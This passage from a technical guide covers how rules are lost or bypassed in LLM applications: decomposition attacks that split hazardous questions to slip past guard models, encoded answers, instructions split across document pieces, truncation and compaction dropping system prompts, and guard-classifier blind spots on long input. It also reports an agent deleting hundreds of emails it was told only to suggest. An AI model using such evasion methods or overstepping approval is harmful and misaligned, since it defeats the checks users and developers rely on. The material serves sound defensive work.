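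This sets no minimum error rate in practice, as Amer and colleagues explain. The infinitely many errors could all be in texts that no customer ever sends. The proof also doesn't cover the shop's notes rule, which is not about the behaviour of programs. The more basic problem with that rule is that nobody has defined which of the endless possible sentences would give away a note.

Amer and colleagues recommend stating a rule of this kind as a tolerated error rate for a particular pattern of use and adversary. The shop might accept no more than one leak in 1,000 attempts by testers who have read the system prompt. It could measure that rate, but no amount of testing could confirm that the assistant will never reveal a note.

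### How far a finite window weakens the argument

A yes-or-no question about texts can be undecidable only if there are infinitely many possible texts. A context window or a length cap makes the number finite, so the question becomes decidable in principle, because a table could list the answer for each text. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to bounded inputs and computers with limited memory, but they add that decades of work on detecting viruses have shown that judging a program's behaviour is still hard in practice.

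Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of just 16 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most would be gibberish, but even the sensible entries could be hard to fill in. For example, a program of a few lines can search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop only if it finds one, so deciding whether it stops means settling the conjecture. With a length cap, the strict proof of impossibility no longer applies, but the practical difficulty is almost unchanged, because a real filter still has to generalise from the examples its developer has seen.

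Limiting how long a program may run helps more. If the application stops every program after ten seconds, the developer only needs to know whether a program does harm in that time, and can find out by first running it with the same inputs in a sealed environment. Code can also watch a program as it runs and stop it just before a forbidden action, as the shop's refund check does. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can enforce a rule without error whenever an algorithm can recognise the forbidden sequences of actions.

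Glukhov and colleagues also have an argument that applies to answers of limited length. Suppose the model can write its answers in any code a user chooses, and the filter has access to the answers but not the code. Any harmless-looking answer could then be an encoded forbidden one, so a filter that had to catch every encoded forbidden answer would have to block every answer.

This argument depends heavily on what the filter can read. The user normally has to explain the encoding in the input, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover a filter that reads both input and output. The shop's filter could also reject answers that look encoded, since customers have no use for them. This would not stop the proof's worst case, a disguised answer that reads like ordinary prose, but a model would have to follow very elaborate instructions to produce one.

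Limited computing time is another obstacle that a length cap does not remove. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The filter doesn't have enough time to work out how the model will interpret the text. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and they don't estimate how often such prompts would succeed against a commercial model. Their proof does rule out a general guarantee that a filter much faster than the model can protect any model.

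### Harmless parts that combine into a harmful whole

The other main argument in *LLM Censorship* applies even when input length is limited. A user can request the parts of a forbidden result in separate conversations and combine them outside the application. Each request and answer is acceptable on its own, so a filter could classify every text correctly and still fail to prevent the result.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who sought remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same things, so the wording of a single request doesn't reveal the fraud.

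A smaller window or a lower cap does not solve this problem. If each answer can contain up to *L* tokens, *m* requests can yield *mL* tokens, and *m* has no limit unless the developer sets one. Halving the cap at most doubles the number of requests the user needs. In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues consider, the filter permits only two answers. Each answer can still carry one bit, and enough bits can represent any text.

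That case assumes a model that follows unusual instructions faithfully and an input filter that lets those instructions through. Ordinary combinations are limited too, because the user has to know which parts to request and how they fit together, and sometimes that knowledge is most of what the user was missing. For example, a model that will print any letter on request doesn't reveal a secret to someone who doesn't know which letters to ask for.

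An experiment the following year showed that software can do some of this work. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a guard model had flagged as unsafe. A small model split each question into innocent-looking ones, sent them to a larger model and combined the answers. The same guard model checked the larger model's inputs and outputs. The researchers measured the gain as *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀), where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the small model's probabilities for the correct answer before and after the exchange.

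On the biology questions, two small models gained 0.95 and 0.59 by this measure, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 with a common jailbreak method. An attack typically took six exchanges, and the guard model raised an average of between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attack. The advantage over the jailbreak was smaller in chemistry, and for one of the two models it was not statistically significant. All the models are now old, but newer models would not necessarily prevent the attack, because each individual answer is one that the larger model is supposed to give. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that limits this kind of leakage makes the model less useful to honest users, who need some of the same information.

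A defender therefore has to consider requests together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* argues for detecting misuse across a user's separate conversations. That works only if the service can tell which requests come from the same user. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that defences fail or block too many legitimate requests when an attacker can keep switching to new identities.

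The shop can prevent harm more easily than the operator of a general chatbot can, because the harm involves the shop's own records. The running total of refunds on each order enforces the $100 limit however many conversations or accounts a customer opens. The shop has no similar total for the notes, because code cannot easily measure how much of a note the assistant has revealed. But it can require a customer to log in before the assistant reads any notes, and let the assistant read only the notes on that customer's account. Every question about a note then comes through one known account, so the shop can limit the number of attempts and review them together.

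## Rejecting, truncating or summarising input that does not fit

A conversation can exceed the context window even when every message is under the per-message cap. The software can then refuse the request with an error, drop some of the text (truncation), or replace earlier text with a summary (compaction). Truncation and compaction can remove a rule from the input, which is a different failure from a model ignoring a rule that is still there.

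### One long document in a small window

Suppose the shop runs a small model with a 4,096-token window. Its system prompt is 300 tokens, and a customer attaches a 6,000-token warranty to the first message. Not counting the role markers and the customer's short question, the input is 6,300 tokens, 2,204 more than the window holds. The window must also hold the answer, so if the code reserves 500 tokens for it, the input can be at most 3,596 tokens.

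| Response | What the model reads | The developer's rules | The warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an error | Nothing | Never at risk, because there is no answer | The customer has to shorten it |
| Cut from the start of the input | The last 3,596 tokens of the warranty | All gone | 60% remains |
| Keep the rules and cut the end of the warranty | The rules and 3,296 tokens of the warranty | Complete | 55% remains |
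| Summarise rules and warranty together | About 800 tokens of summary | Whatever the summary repeats | Main points only |
| Keep the rules and summarise the warranty | The rules and about 800 tokens of summary | Complete | Main points only |

The warranty is too long for this model to summarise in one call, so the code can split it into two pieces of 3,000 tokens, ask for a 400-token summary of each, and put both summaries after the original system prompt. The final input is 1,100 tokens, and the job takes three calls instead of one.

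If the code summarises the system prompt along with the warranty, each piece is 3,150 tokens long and the rules make up less than a tenth of the first. If the summary shortened every part by the same proportion, the rules would get 38 tokens, or about 25 English words.

Dropping whole messages doesn't work here. The 6,000-token message is too long even without the system prompt, and if it is dropped there is nothing to answer. Software that drops whole messages has to either return an error or cut into the message itself.

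### Errors

OpenAI's Responses interface by default returns an error if a request's input exceeds the model's context window, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 also return an error, rather than truncating silently, when the prompt and output together exceed the window, according to Anthropic. OpenAI counts output and reasoning tokens towards the window too, so an input that fits by itself can still leave too little room for a complete answer.

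The main drawback of rejecting input that is too long is that later requests fail too, because each one carries the same history plus a new message. Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report*, which covers testing of an AI shopping assistant, describes an earlier test that failed at the seventh turn, at about 272,000 input tokens. The application therefore has to catch the error and offer the customer a way to continue, such as removing an attachment or starting a new session.

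### Which text truncation drops

Truncation lets the conversation continue, but it can remove the rules, depending on which part of the text is cut. LangChain, a library for building language-model applications, has a setting that removes tokens from the start of any prompt longer than a limit, which is 2,048 tokens by default. The system prompt usually comes first, so it is removed first.

OpenAI's truncation setting has two values, "disabled" and "auto". With "disabled", the service returns an error when the input does not fit. With "auto", it drops items (messages, tool calls or tool results) from the beginning of the conversation. A system prompt sent as the first message could therefore be dropped, as OpenAI mentions no exception for it.

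OpenAI used to describe "auto" differently. Its *Class Response.Truncation* reference page describes the setting as dropping items "in the middle of the conversation", which would spare an opening system prompt. A user quoted that wording in *Documentation issues*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, and complained that it didn't specify how much text the service drops or at what length. The change in wording doesn't show whether the behaviour changed or only the description. A developer who relied on the older description may have put the rules at the start of the conversation, where the newer one says the cutting begins.

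"Auto" has also cut text long before the window was full. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a March 2026 thread on the same forum, a user gave GPT-5.2 a single message of about 137,000 tokens, roughly half of the model's maximum input. With "auto" on, OpenAI's token counter reported only 72,002 tokens. When the user split the text into two messages of about 68,000 tokens each, the count was the same with "auto" on or off. The limit seems to have applied to each item separately, which the documentation doesn't mention. These forum users' tests were on an older model and don't show which part of the text was cut, but they are still a good reason not to put rules in the same message as a long attachment.

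OpenAI's interface for voice conversations instead drops the oldest messages by default when the input reaches 28,672 tokens, though developers can turn truncation off (Bakkum, 2025, *Developer notes on the Realtime API*). The instructions and tool definitions have a separate limit of 16,384 tokens, which leaves at least 12,288 for the conversation. *Class RealtimeTruncationRetentionRatio* describes a related setting as the share of "post-instruction" tokens to keep, which suggests that the service does not truncate the instructions.

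That setting exists because truncation interferes with caching. Each time the service drops the oldest message, the start of the conversation changes, and the provider can reuse less of its stored computation. Bakkum's remedy is to drop more text less often. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, the conversation can grow to 26,672 tokens. If the service keeps 80% of that when it truncates, it removes about 5,300 tokens at once. At 500 tokens a turn, it then truncates about once every ten turns instead of every turn.

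Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, offers truncation by relevance instead of age. According to its *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?*, the service splits documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance, and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. It never drops the last few messages, and it returns an error if those messages plus a single document are too long to fit.

This would suit a customer with one question about a long warranty, but it would be a poor way to supply rules. If the shop provided its refund policy as a document, the service could rank the policy low for a question about a late delivery and drop it. A document's writer also has some influence over its rank, because wording that resembles the question scores higher.

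### Whether Ollama keeps the system message

Ollama runs models on a user's own computer or server. Its users run into overflow early because the default context window depends on the machine's graphics memory as well as the model. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000 tokens for machines with less than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 32,000 for 24 to 48, and 256,000 above that, and recommends at least 64,000 for agents. Ollama's FAQ still gives a single default of 4,096 tokens.

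Accounts conflict on what Ollama cuts from input that is too long. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a chapter of a course on Ollama, says Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error while "preserving system messages where it can". But in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user reported in October 2025 that Ollama had cut off the instruction. The source code explains both accounts, because Ollama could truncate the same request twice.

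Ollama 0.5.13 shortened long prompts in up to two steps. It first selected whole messages, starting with the newest and adding older ones for as long as they fitted alongside the system messages. According to a comment in the code, this step always included the latest message and the system messages. If the prompt was still too long, the part of the program that runs the model kept a few tokens at the start and removed the ones after them until the rest fitted, regardless of the role of the message they came from.

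The user's log shows this second cut. The window was 4,096 tokens, the prompt was 4,339, and Ollama was set to keep the first 4. It therefore removed the next 243 tokens, where a system prompt normally sits.

When a request contains only a system message and one user message, and they are too long to fit together, the code for the first cut also drops the system message, which the comment doesn't mention. This happens to the shop when a customer attaches the warranty to the first message. The first cut removes all 300 tokens of rules, and the second trims the warranty to its first 4 tokens and last 4,092. If the warranty comes later in the conversation, the first cut keeps the rules, but the second removes all but 4 of their tokens.

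A slightly shorter document is in some ways worse. A 3,900-token warranty fits in the window by itself but not with the rules, so the first cut drops the rules and the second, which would have logged a warning, never happens. The first cut leaves only a debug entry, which Ollama doesn't record unless someone has turned on detailed logging.

Ollama has changed a good deal since then. Version 0.30 runs models in a common file format through another program, llama.cpp, according to Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026). llama.cpp's own server rejects overlong prompts with an error, a change recorded in its *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length*. PulseAugur's *Ollama Releases v0.30.9 with Architecture Support and Bug Fixes* reports that Ollama 0.30.9 added an error check for messages that exceed the context window.

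Ollama 0.40.16, released on 9 November, no longer silently truncates input by default on its interface modelled on OpenAI's Responses API, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). The note mentions only that interface. A developer who uses another interface or an older version can test for silent truncation by putting a distinctive rule in the system prompt, sending an overlong message and checking whether the answer follows the rule.

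### What a summary keeps

Compaction normally has to start before the window is full, because a model must read the conversation to summarise it. OpenAI lets developers set the number of tokens that triggers compaction. Its separate compaction endpoint accepts only text that still fits in the model's window, so it can't compact a request containing a document larger than the window.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes compaction in its software development kit (SDK). After each response, the SDK adds up the tokens in use. When the total passes a threshold, 100,000 by default, the SDK inserts a user message asking Claude for a summary and replaces the entire message history with that summary. In Anthropic's example, this leaves 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The default summary is meant to include the user's constraints and preferences and any promises made to the user. Anthropic generally prefers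 its server-side compaction, and advises against the SDK version for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

A request to Claude carries the system prompt in its own field, so replacing the messages with a summary doesn't change it. A rule given in the chat remains only if the summary includes it, and *Governance Decay* found that such rules can disappear. The summary may also make a rule less precise, for example by shortening "No more than $100 per order" to "refund limit $100", which leaves unclear what the limit applies to.

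The summary also mixes sources. In Anthropic's example, it comes back as an assistant message, so a user's instruction and a sentence from an attachment get the same role marker. If the attachment contained an instruction, that instruction may now appear in text marked as the model's own.

Long tasks go through compaction many times. If each summary independently had a 95% chance of keeping a particular rule, the rule would survive ten rounds about 60% of the time.

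A developer who uses Anthropic's kit can read the summary and search it for a rule. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that people can't read, so developers can only find out whether a rule survived by testing how the model behaves afterwards. OpenAI also requires an application that defined a tool only in one request's settings to supply the tool again on later turns that need it.

Clearing old tool results is often safer than summarising everything. Anthropic's service can do this once the input passes 100,000 tokens. By default it keeps the three most recent tool uses, and it leaves a placeholder for each result it removes. Users' messages stay word for word. However, clearing would also remove rules that the model read from a file, such as the policy file in Gamage's experiment, because they arrived as a tool result. The developer can prevent this by exempting the tool that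 read the file.

### The OpenClaw incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to accounts such as email. In February 2026 Summer Yue of Meta told it to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It deleted hundreds of emails instead. Yue says this happened because compaction lost her instruction.

That is her own account of the cause, and an agent that still had the instruction but ignored it could have deleted the same emails. Her explanation fits how compaction works in OpenClaw, since she gave the instruction in the chat and compaction replaces the chat history with a saved summary. OpenClaw also has a separate process, pruning, which trims only old tool results. An agent usually receives the emails it reads as tool results, so pruning might have freed enough space without removing her instruction.

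If the instruction had been in the system prompt, it would not have been summarised, but the model could still have failed to follow it. If the deletion function had required a person's approval, she would not have lost any emails even when the instruction was lost.

### Keeping the rules in every request

The most reliable way to keep rules in the input is to set space aside for them before adding anything else. If *W* is the window, *S* the system prompt, *T* the tool definitions, *A* the longest allowed answer, including any reasoning, and *M* a margin for counting errors, the space left for the conversation and documents is

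*D* = *W* − *S* − *T* − *A* − *M*

For the shop, with no tools and a margin of 100 tokens, *D* is 4,096 − 300 − 500 − 100, or 3,196 tokens. The code then truncates or summarises only the text that must fit into *D*. If *D* is zero or negative, the rules themselves are too long for the window, and the code should return an error.

Some libraries already work this way. According to *Build the Chat Prompt*, the kani library first includes the system prompt and any messages the developer has marked for permanent inclusion, then adds as many of the latest messages as fit. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lets developers pin messages to protect them from trimming. For example, an application could pin a user's instruction to wait for approval. Every pinned message reduces *D* for the rest of the conversation, so the application also needs to limit how much it pins.

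The code should insert the original rules into every request, even when the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI lets an application continue from an earlier response by sending only its identifier and the new message. According to OpenAI, the text in the "instructions" field doesn't carry over. If a developer fills in that field only on the first request, the assistant has no system prompt from the second request on, even in a short conversation.

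Before each call, the code can check that the assembled input contains the exact text of the rules. This catches mistakes in the application but not truncation on the provider's side. The code can detect that by comparing its own token count with the input count the provider reports. The forum users found the 72,000-token cut this way. Small differences are normal, but a gap of tens of thousands of tokens means text is missing.

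A useful log records which items the application dropped, when it dropped them, and whether the rules were still in the final input. When Anthropic's service clears tool results, the response includes the number cleared and how many tokens they contained. Because the clearing happens on Anthropic's servers, the application still has the full history, and a developer can later reconstruct the input the model received when it made a mistake.

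If losing a rule could cause serious damage, an error is usually better than truncation. The shop might accept truncated warranty text when a customer asks about battery life, but refuse to process a refund unless the whole claim fits. It can also keep approval requirements in code. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, OpenAI provides a setting that requires approval for every call or only for named tools. The setting is part of the request, not the prompt, so summarising the conversation can't erase it, but the application has to include it whenever it supplies the tools.

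## Separate classifiers that read long input in pieces

Length caps and pattern searches don't take a text's meaning into account, so many developers add a guard model, which labels text going into or out of the main model as safe or unsafe. The application's code then refuses flagged text, removes it or sends it to a person.

Some guard models, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, are small encoders, which score text but can't generate it. Prompt Guard 2 converts its scores for "benign" and "malicious" into probabilities, and the application's code compares the "malicious" probability with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through. Other guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard series, are language models further trained to answer with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". They can follow a longer list of rules but cost more to run.

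A guard model detects only the kind of text it was trained to detect. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the classifier flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. A customer who politely asks what the staff notes say is not trying to override instructions. To enforce the rule about the notes, the shop would need a guard that checks the assistant's answers, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which applies a policy the developer writes.

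### Why a guard's window is small

A guard model runs on every message, so it adds delay and cost to every answer. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) measured several guards on the same type of graphics processor. Small encoders took 12 to 19 milliseconds per text and used less than 1 GB of memory, while Llama Guard 2 took 141 milliseconds and used 16 GB. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model judges and cloud safety services often add 250 to 900 milliseconds to a request, while its own small local filter takes about 38 milliseconds.

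Small encoders usually have small context windows. Prompt Guard 2 reads 512 tokens at a time, which is about 300 to 400 English words, or 1/2,000 of a million-token window. Such an encoder compares every token with every other, so doubling the window quadruples the number of comparisons. Reading 128,000 tokens at once would take about 16 billion comparisons in each attention head, while reading them in 250 pieces of 512 takes about 66 million.

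The developer has to find out what a guard does with text beyond its window. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors with their documented settings. Eleven truncated long input, so an instruction late in a long warranty would never reach the classifier.

Hosted services also differ in how they handle long input. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* returns an error for calls over 10,000 characters, and TrueFoundry's *azure prompt shield* gives the same limit. Google's Model Armor skips files larger than 4 MB, according to Google Cloud, so an application that treats the absence of a warning as approval would let such a file through unscanned. Two versions of the Google Cloud documentation give different limits for how much text the prompt-injection filter reads, 10,000 tokens and 65,536 tokens. A developer can test the actual limit by putting a known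 test phrase at the end of a long file.

### Splitting a document and scoring the pieces

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This is chunking, and the code for it is short:

1. Convert the text to tokens with the guard's own tokenizer.
2. Cut it into pieces of *w* tokens, starting a new piece every *s* tokens.
3. Score each piece separately.
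4. Flag the whole document if the highest score is above the threshold.

If a document of *L* tokens is longer than one piece, splitting it into *w*-token pieces that start *s* tokens apart gives (*L* − *w*)/*s* + 1 pieces, rounded up. With 512-token pieces and no overlap, a 128,000-token document gives 250 pieces.

If the pieces don't overlap, a boundary can cut a harmful passage in two and leave neither half recognisable. A 100-token passage at a random position has about a 19% chance of crossing a boundary between 512-token pieces. If each piece repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, every passage of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. This splits the document into 333 pieces instead of 250, which takes a third more computation. Sheltron, one of the detectors that Liu tested, uses 1,024-token pieces that start every 768 tokens, which keeps passages of up to 256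 tokens whole in at least one piece.

Scoring pieces in parallel reduces the delay but not the total work. Meta reports that classifying one 512-token piece takes 92.4 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, so scoring 250 pieces one after another would take about 23 seconds. A smaller version takes 19.3 milliseconds per piece, or about 5 seconds for all 250. On Meta's private English test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the smaller version caught 88.7% of attacks and the larger one caught 97.5%. The gap is wider in other languages because Meta built the smaller version on a model without multilingual training.

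An application that runs several checks also needs a rule for when one can't be completed. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that splits long text for Microsoft's service, sends each piece in its own call, and by default blocks the request if the service fails or times out. The timeout applies to each call, so checking a long document can take far longer than the timeout.

Smaller pieces make a short harmful passage easier to detect, because the passage fills more of the piece. They also create more chances for a false alarm. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads. Smaller pieces lowered most detectors' miss rates but raised their false positive rates, and no detector balanced the two well at any piece size.

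### How false alarms add up

False alarms build up over pieces just as chance pattern matches do over pages. If a guard flags each harmless piece with probability *f*, and its errors on different pieces are independent, it passes all *N* pieces of a harmless document with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of a false alarm on the document is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

| False alarms per piece | 10 pieces | 50 pieces | 250 pieces |
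|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% |

A guard with a 1% false positive rate per piece would flag nearly every harmless document of 128,000 tokens. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, the guard can raise a false alarm on only about 0.004% of pieces, or one in 25,000. To be 95% confident that the guard meets this rate, a developer would need to test it on about 75,000 independent harmless pieces without a single false alarm.

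Independence is a strong assumption, because pieces of the same document resemble each other. A computer-security handbook may set off false alarms on many pages and a washing-machine warranty on none. If false alarms cluster like this, the guard wrongly flags fewer documents than the formula predicts, but it keeps flagging the same kinds. The share of documents wrongly flagged can't exceed *N* times *f*, however the errors are related, so a rate of 0.004% per piece keeps that share within 1% for documents of 250 pieces.

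Liu's results allow a rough check of the formula. Liu collected 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated assistant tasks, or about 3.5 outputs per task. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, and 69.1% of the tasks had at least one flagged output. The formula gives 71%, so this detector's false alarms were nearly independent. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of the outputs, for which the formula gives 74% of tasks. The measured figure was only 53.6%, so its false alarms were strongly clustered within tasks.

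The rate per piece also depends on the kind of text. Across the fifteen detectors, Liu found false positive rates on harmless tool outputs from 0% to over 90%. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change. Rates on one set of tool outputs predicted rates on another fairly well, but rates on ordinary prose did not. The shop should therefore measure *f* on its own order records, receipts and warranties.

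Reported false-alarm rates for Prompt Guard 2 conflict. The larger version flagged 0.1% of the short prose passages that Liu tested and 0.6% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. In *LongPIBench*, however, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 100% of clean documents, depending on the type, and missed at most 5% of those with an injected instruction. False alarms accumulating across pieces can't alone explain the higher rates. At 0.1% per piece, a document would need more than 500 pieces to reach a 41% chance of a false alarm, and the documents in *LongPIBench* run to tens of thousands of tokens at most. Differences in the kind of text or the threshold may explain the rest. Liu and colleagues also don't state how they fed the classifier documents longer than its window, so their figures are weak evidence about chunking.

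Requiring two flagged pieces instead of one reduces false alarms. With 250 pieces and *f* at 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm falls from 22% to about 2.6% if errors are independent. But an instruction that fits in one piece would then get through unless a second piece was also flagged. Sending a flagged piece to a slower, more accurate classifier avoids that problem.

### Harm that no single piece contains

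Flagging a document when any piece looks harmful works only if the harm is visible within a single piece. Suppose a supplier's file contains two ordinary-looking passages, forty pages apart, that form an instruction to the shop's assistant only when combined. The main model reads both passages and can combine them, but the classifier scores each piece separately. If each piece could just as well have come from a normal document, the classifier must either pass the file or also flag normal documents. More training can't fix this, because the classifier never receives both passages at once. Overlapping the pieces helps only when the passages are close together.

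Splitting can also make harmless text look worse. A security guide may quote an attack as an example and explain it on the next page. A classifier that receives only the piece with the quotation may flag it.

A guard with a larger window can read the whole file as a second check, and a guard on the output can look in the assistant's answer for the combined effect of an instruction split across pieces. Published miss rates are weak evidence of how often guards miss split instructions, because tests such as *LongPIBench* usually put the harmful instruction in one continuous passage.

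### Guards that read the whole text

Guards built on language models often have context windows large enough for an entire document. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) uses a needle-in-a-haystack test to check whether guards can make use of these windows. The researchers took short passages that earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe, and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia text until it reached one of eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. To keep the filler from affecting the result, they removed any Wikipedia passage that any of a group of guard models had flagged. They also varied the position of the labelled passage and whether the filler was on a related subject, which produced 30,400 test texts.

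The main measure was unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that a guard flags, which is 100% minus its miss rate. Between the shortest and longest texts, it fell by 50 percentage points on average. These are seven of the fifteen rows of results, in percent:

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| PolyGuard | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
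| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 57 | 44 | 39 | 31 | 10 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| WildGuard | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 |

The fifteen rows cover thirteen models, because two Qwen models each appear with a strict and a loose setting. The strict setting treats borderline text as unsafe. Three rows rise again at the longest lengths, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as steady. NemotronGuard V2, for example, rises from 17% to 25%.

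Accuracy on short texts predicted accuracy on long ones poorly. WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-Safeguard at 256 words but detected almost nothing at 32,768. This was partly because it gave no readable verdict on about 40% of the longest texts, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong. An application could instead block any text that gets no readable verdict, which would reduce misses but add false alarms.

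As texts got longer, the share of safe ones that guards correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points on average, but guards differed widely. WildGuard passed 84% of the shortest safe texts but only 57% of the longest, again largely because of unreadable verdicts. Several other guards passed more safe texts as length grew because they flagged fewer texts, both safe and harmful.

Guards detected an unsafe passage at the very beginning or end of a text more often than one in the middle, with a gap of 31 points for prompts of 16,384 words. Filler on a related subject raised recall by 2 to 4 points compared with random filler. Recall still fell by 33 to 41 points across six guards when the filler was conversations, program code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia.

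Another kind of guard, which compares a model's hidden states with stored examples, also does worse on longer inputs. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) reports that the guard's ranking score (0.5 is chance) was 0.777 on inputs of up to 256 tokens and 0.587 on inputs above 1,000 tokens.

### Dilution or length

Adding harmless filler around an unsafe passage makes the text longer and the passage a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts that were just as long but contained only the unsafe passage, repeated. As length increased, average recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5% on the repeated passages and from 76.0% to 25.1% on the texts with filler. Length alone therefore lowers recall, but much less than dilution does.

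The researchers then measured the attention from the last token before the verdict in six of the guards. Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of this attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. The texts grew by a factor of 128, so the drop was far smaller than in the earlier toy calculation, where dilution is almost proportional to length. But it was enough to change verdicts. A guard flags a text when its "unsafe" score is higher than its "safe" score. The difference between these scores shrank in all six models, and in several it often became negative.

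Across guards and input lengths, less attention on the unsafe passage went with smaller score differences and lower recall, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length. They acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that lost attention causes the misses, so they also changed the attention directly. About 5% of each guard's attention heads were consistently good at picking out the unsafe passage. Multiplying those heads' attention to it by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads didn't help. The effect is therefore real, but small compared with a 50-point drop.

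Hiding all the filler from the guard had a larger effect, raising recall from 47.8% to 70.2% on texts of 8,192 words or more. Showing the guard an equally short stretch of filler instead lowered recall to 24.0%. Shortening the text therefore helps only if the unsafe passage is still in it, which is a good reason to read every piece instead of a sample.

### What chunking and sharpening recover

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that need no new training. Chunking splits the input into non-overlapping pieces of 64 to 512 words. Attention sharpening divides the scores in the selected attention heads by a number below 1 before the softmax, which widens the gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens. In the toy calculation, dividing by 0.5 would raise the rule's weight among 100,000 tokens from 0.15% to 18%.

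In both cases the guard first reads the whole text. If it flags the text, that result is final. Otherwise, the software looks up the best setting for a text of that length and type and runs the guard again with it. The researchers chose these settings using part of the needle test, then measured six guards on the rest of that test and on four others. They scored some tests by recall and others by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe.

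| | Guard alone | With chunking | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on five tests | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| Tokens processed, 256-word texts | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens processed, 32,768-word texts | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |
| False positive rate, needle test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| False positive rate, first test of long answers | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| False positive rate, second test of long answers | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

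Chunking raised scores by about 22 points on average, and sharpening by about 13. Chunking mostly helped guards that did badly on long text: NemotronGuard V3 gained 40 points, while PolyGuard lost 0.1. Sharpening adds fewer false alarms and takes less compute on long texts, but it requires access to the guard's internal calculations, so it can't be used with hosted services.

The average score makes chunking look better than it would be for the shop. In the needle test, 58% of the texts were unsafe, so catching more of them outweighed a rise in false alarms from 17% to 29%. Almost all of the shop's attachments are harmless, so wrongly flagging an extra 12% of them would be a serious problem. The test somewhat exaggerates this problem, because some of its safe passages come from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms.

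The appendix to *LongGuard* also gives the false positive rate for each fixed piece size, without the lookup. The number of pieces is in brackets.

| Text length | 64-word pieces | 128-word | 256-word | 512-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 22% (4) | 18% (2) | 14% (1) | 14% (1) |
| 4,096 words | 44% (64) | 35% (32) | 28% (16) | 22% (8) |
| 32,768 words | 75% (512) | 58% (256) | 45% (128) | 35% (64) |

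False alarms rise with the number of pieces, but more slowly than the formula predicts if every piece has the 14% rate of the shortest texts. At that rate, 64 pieces would almost always produce an alarm, but the measured rate was 35%. This is probably because the filler had already passed other guards. If the labelled passage accounts for the 14%, each of the other 63 pieces caused a false alarm only about 0.4% of the time. Real documents aren't screened this way, so their false alarms could rise faster.

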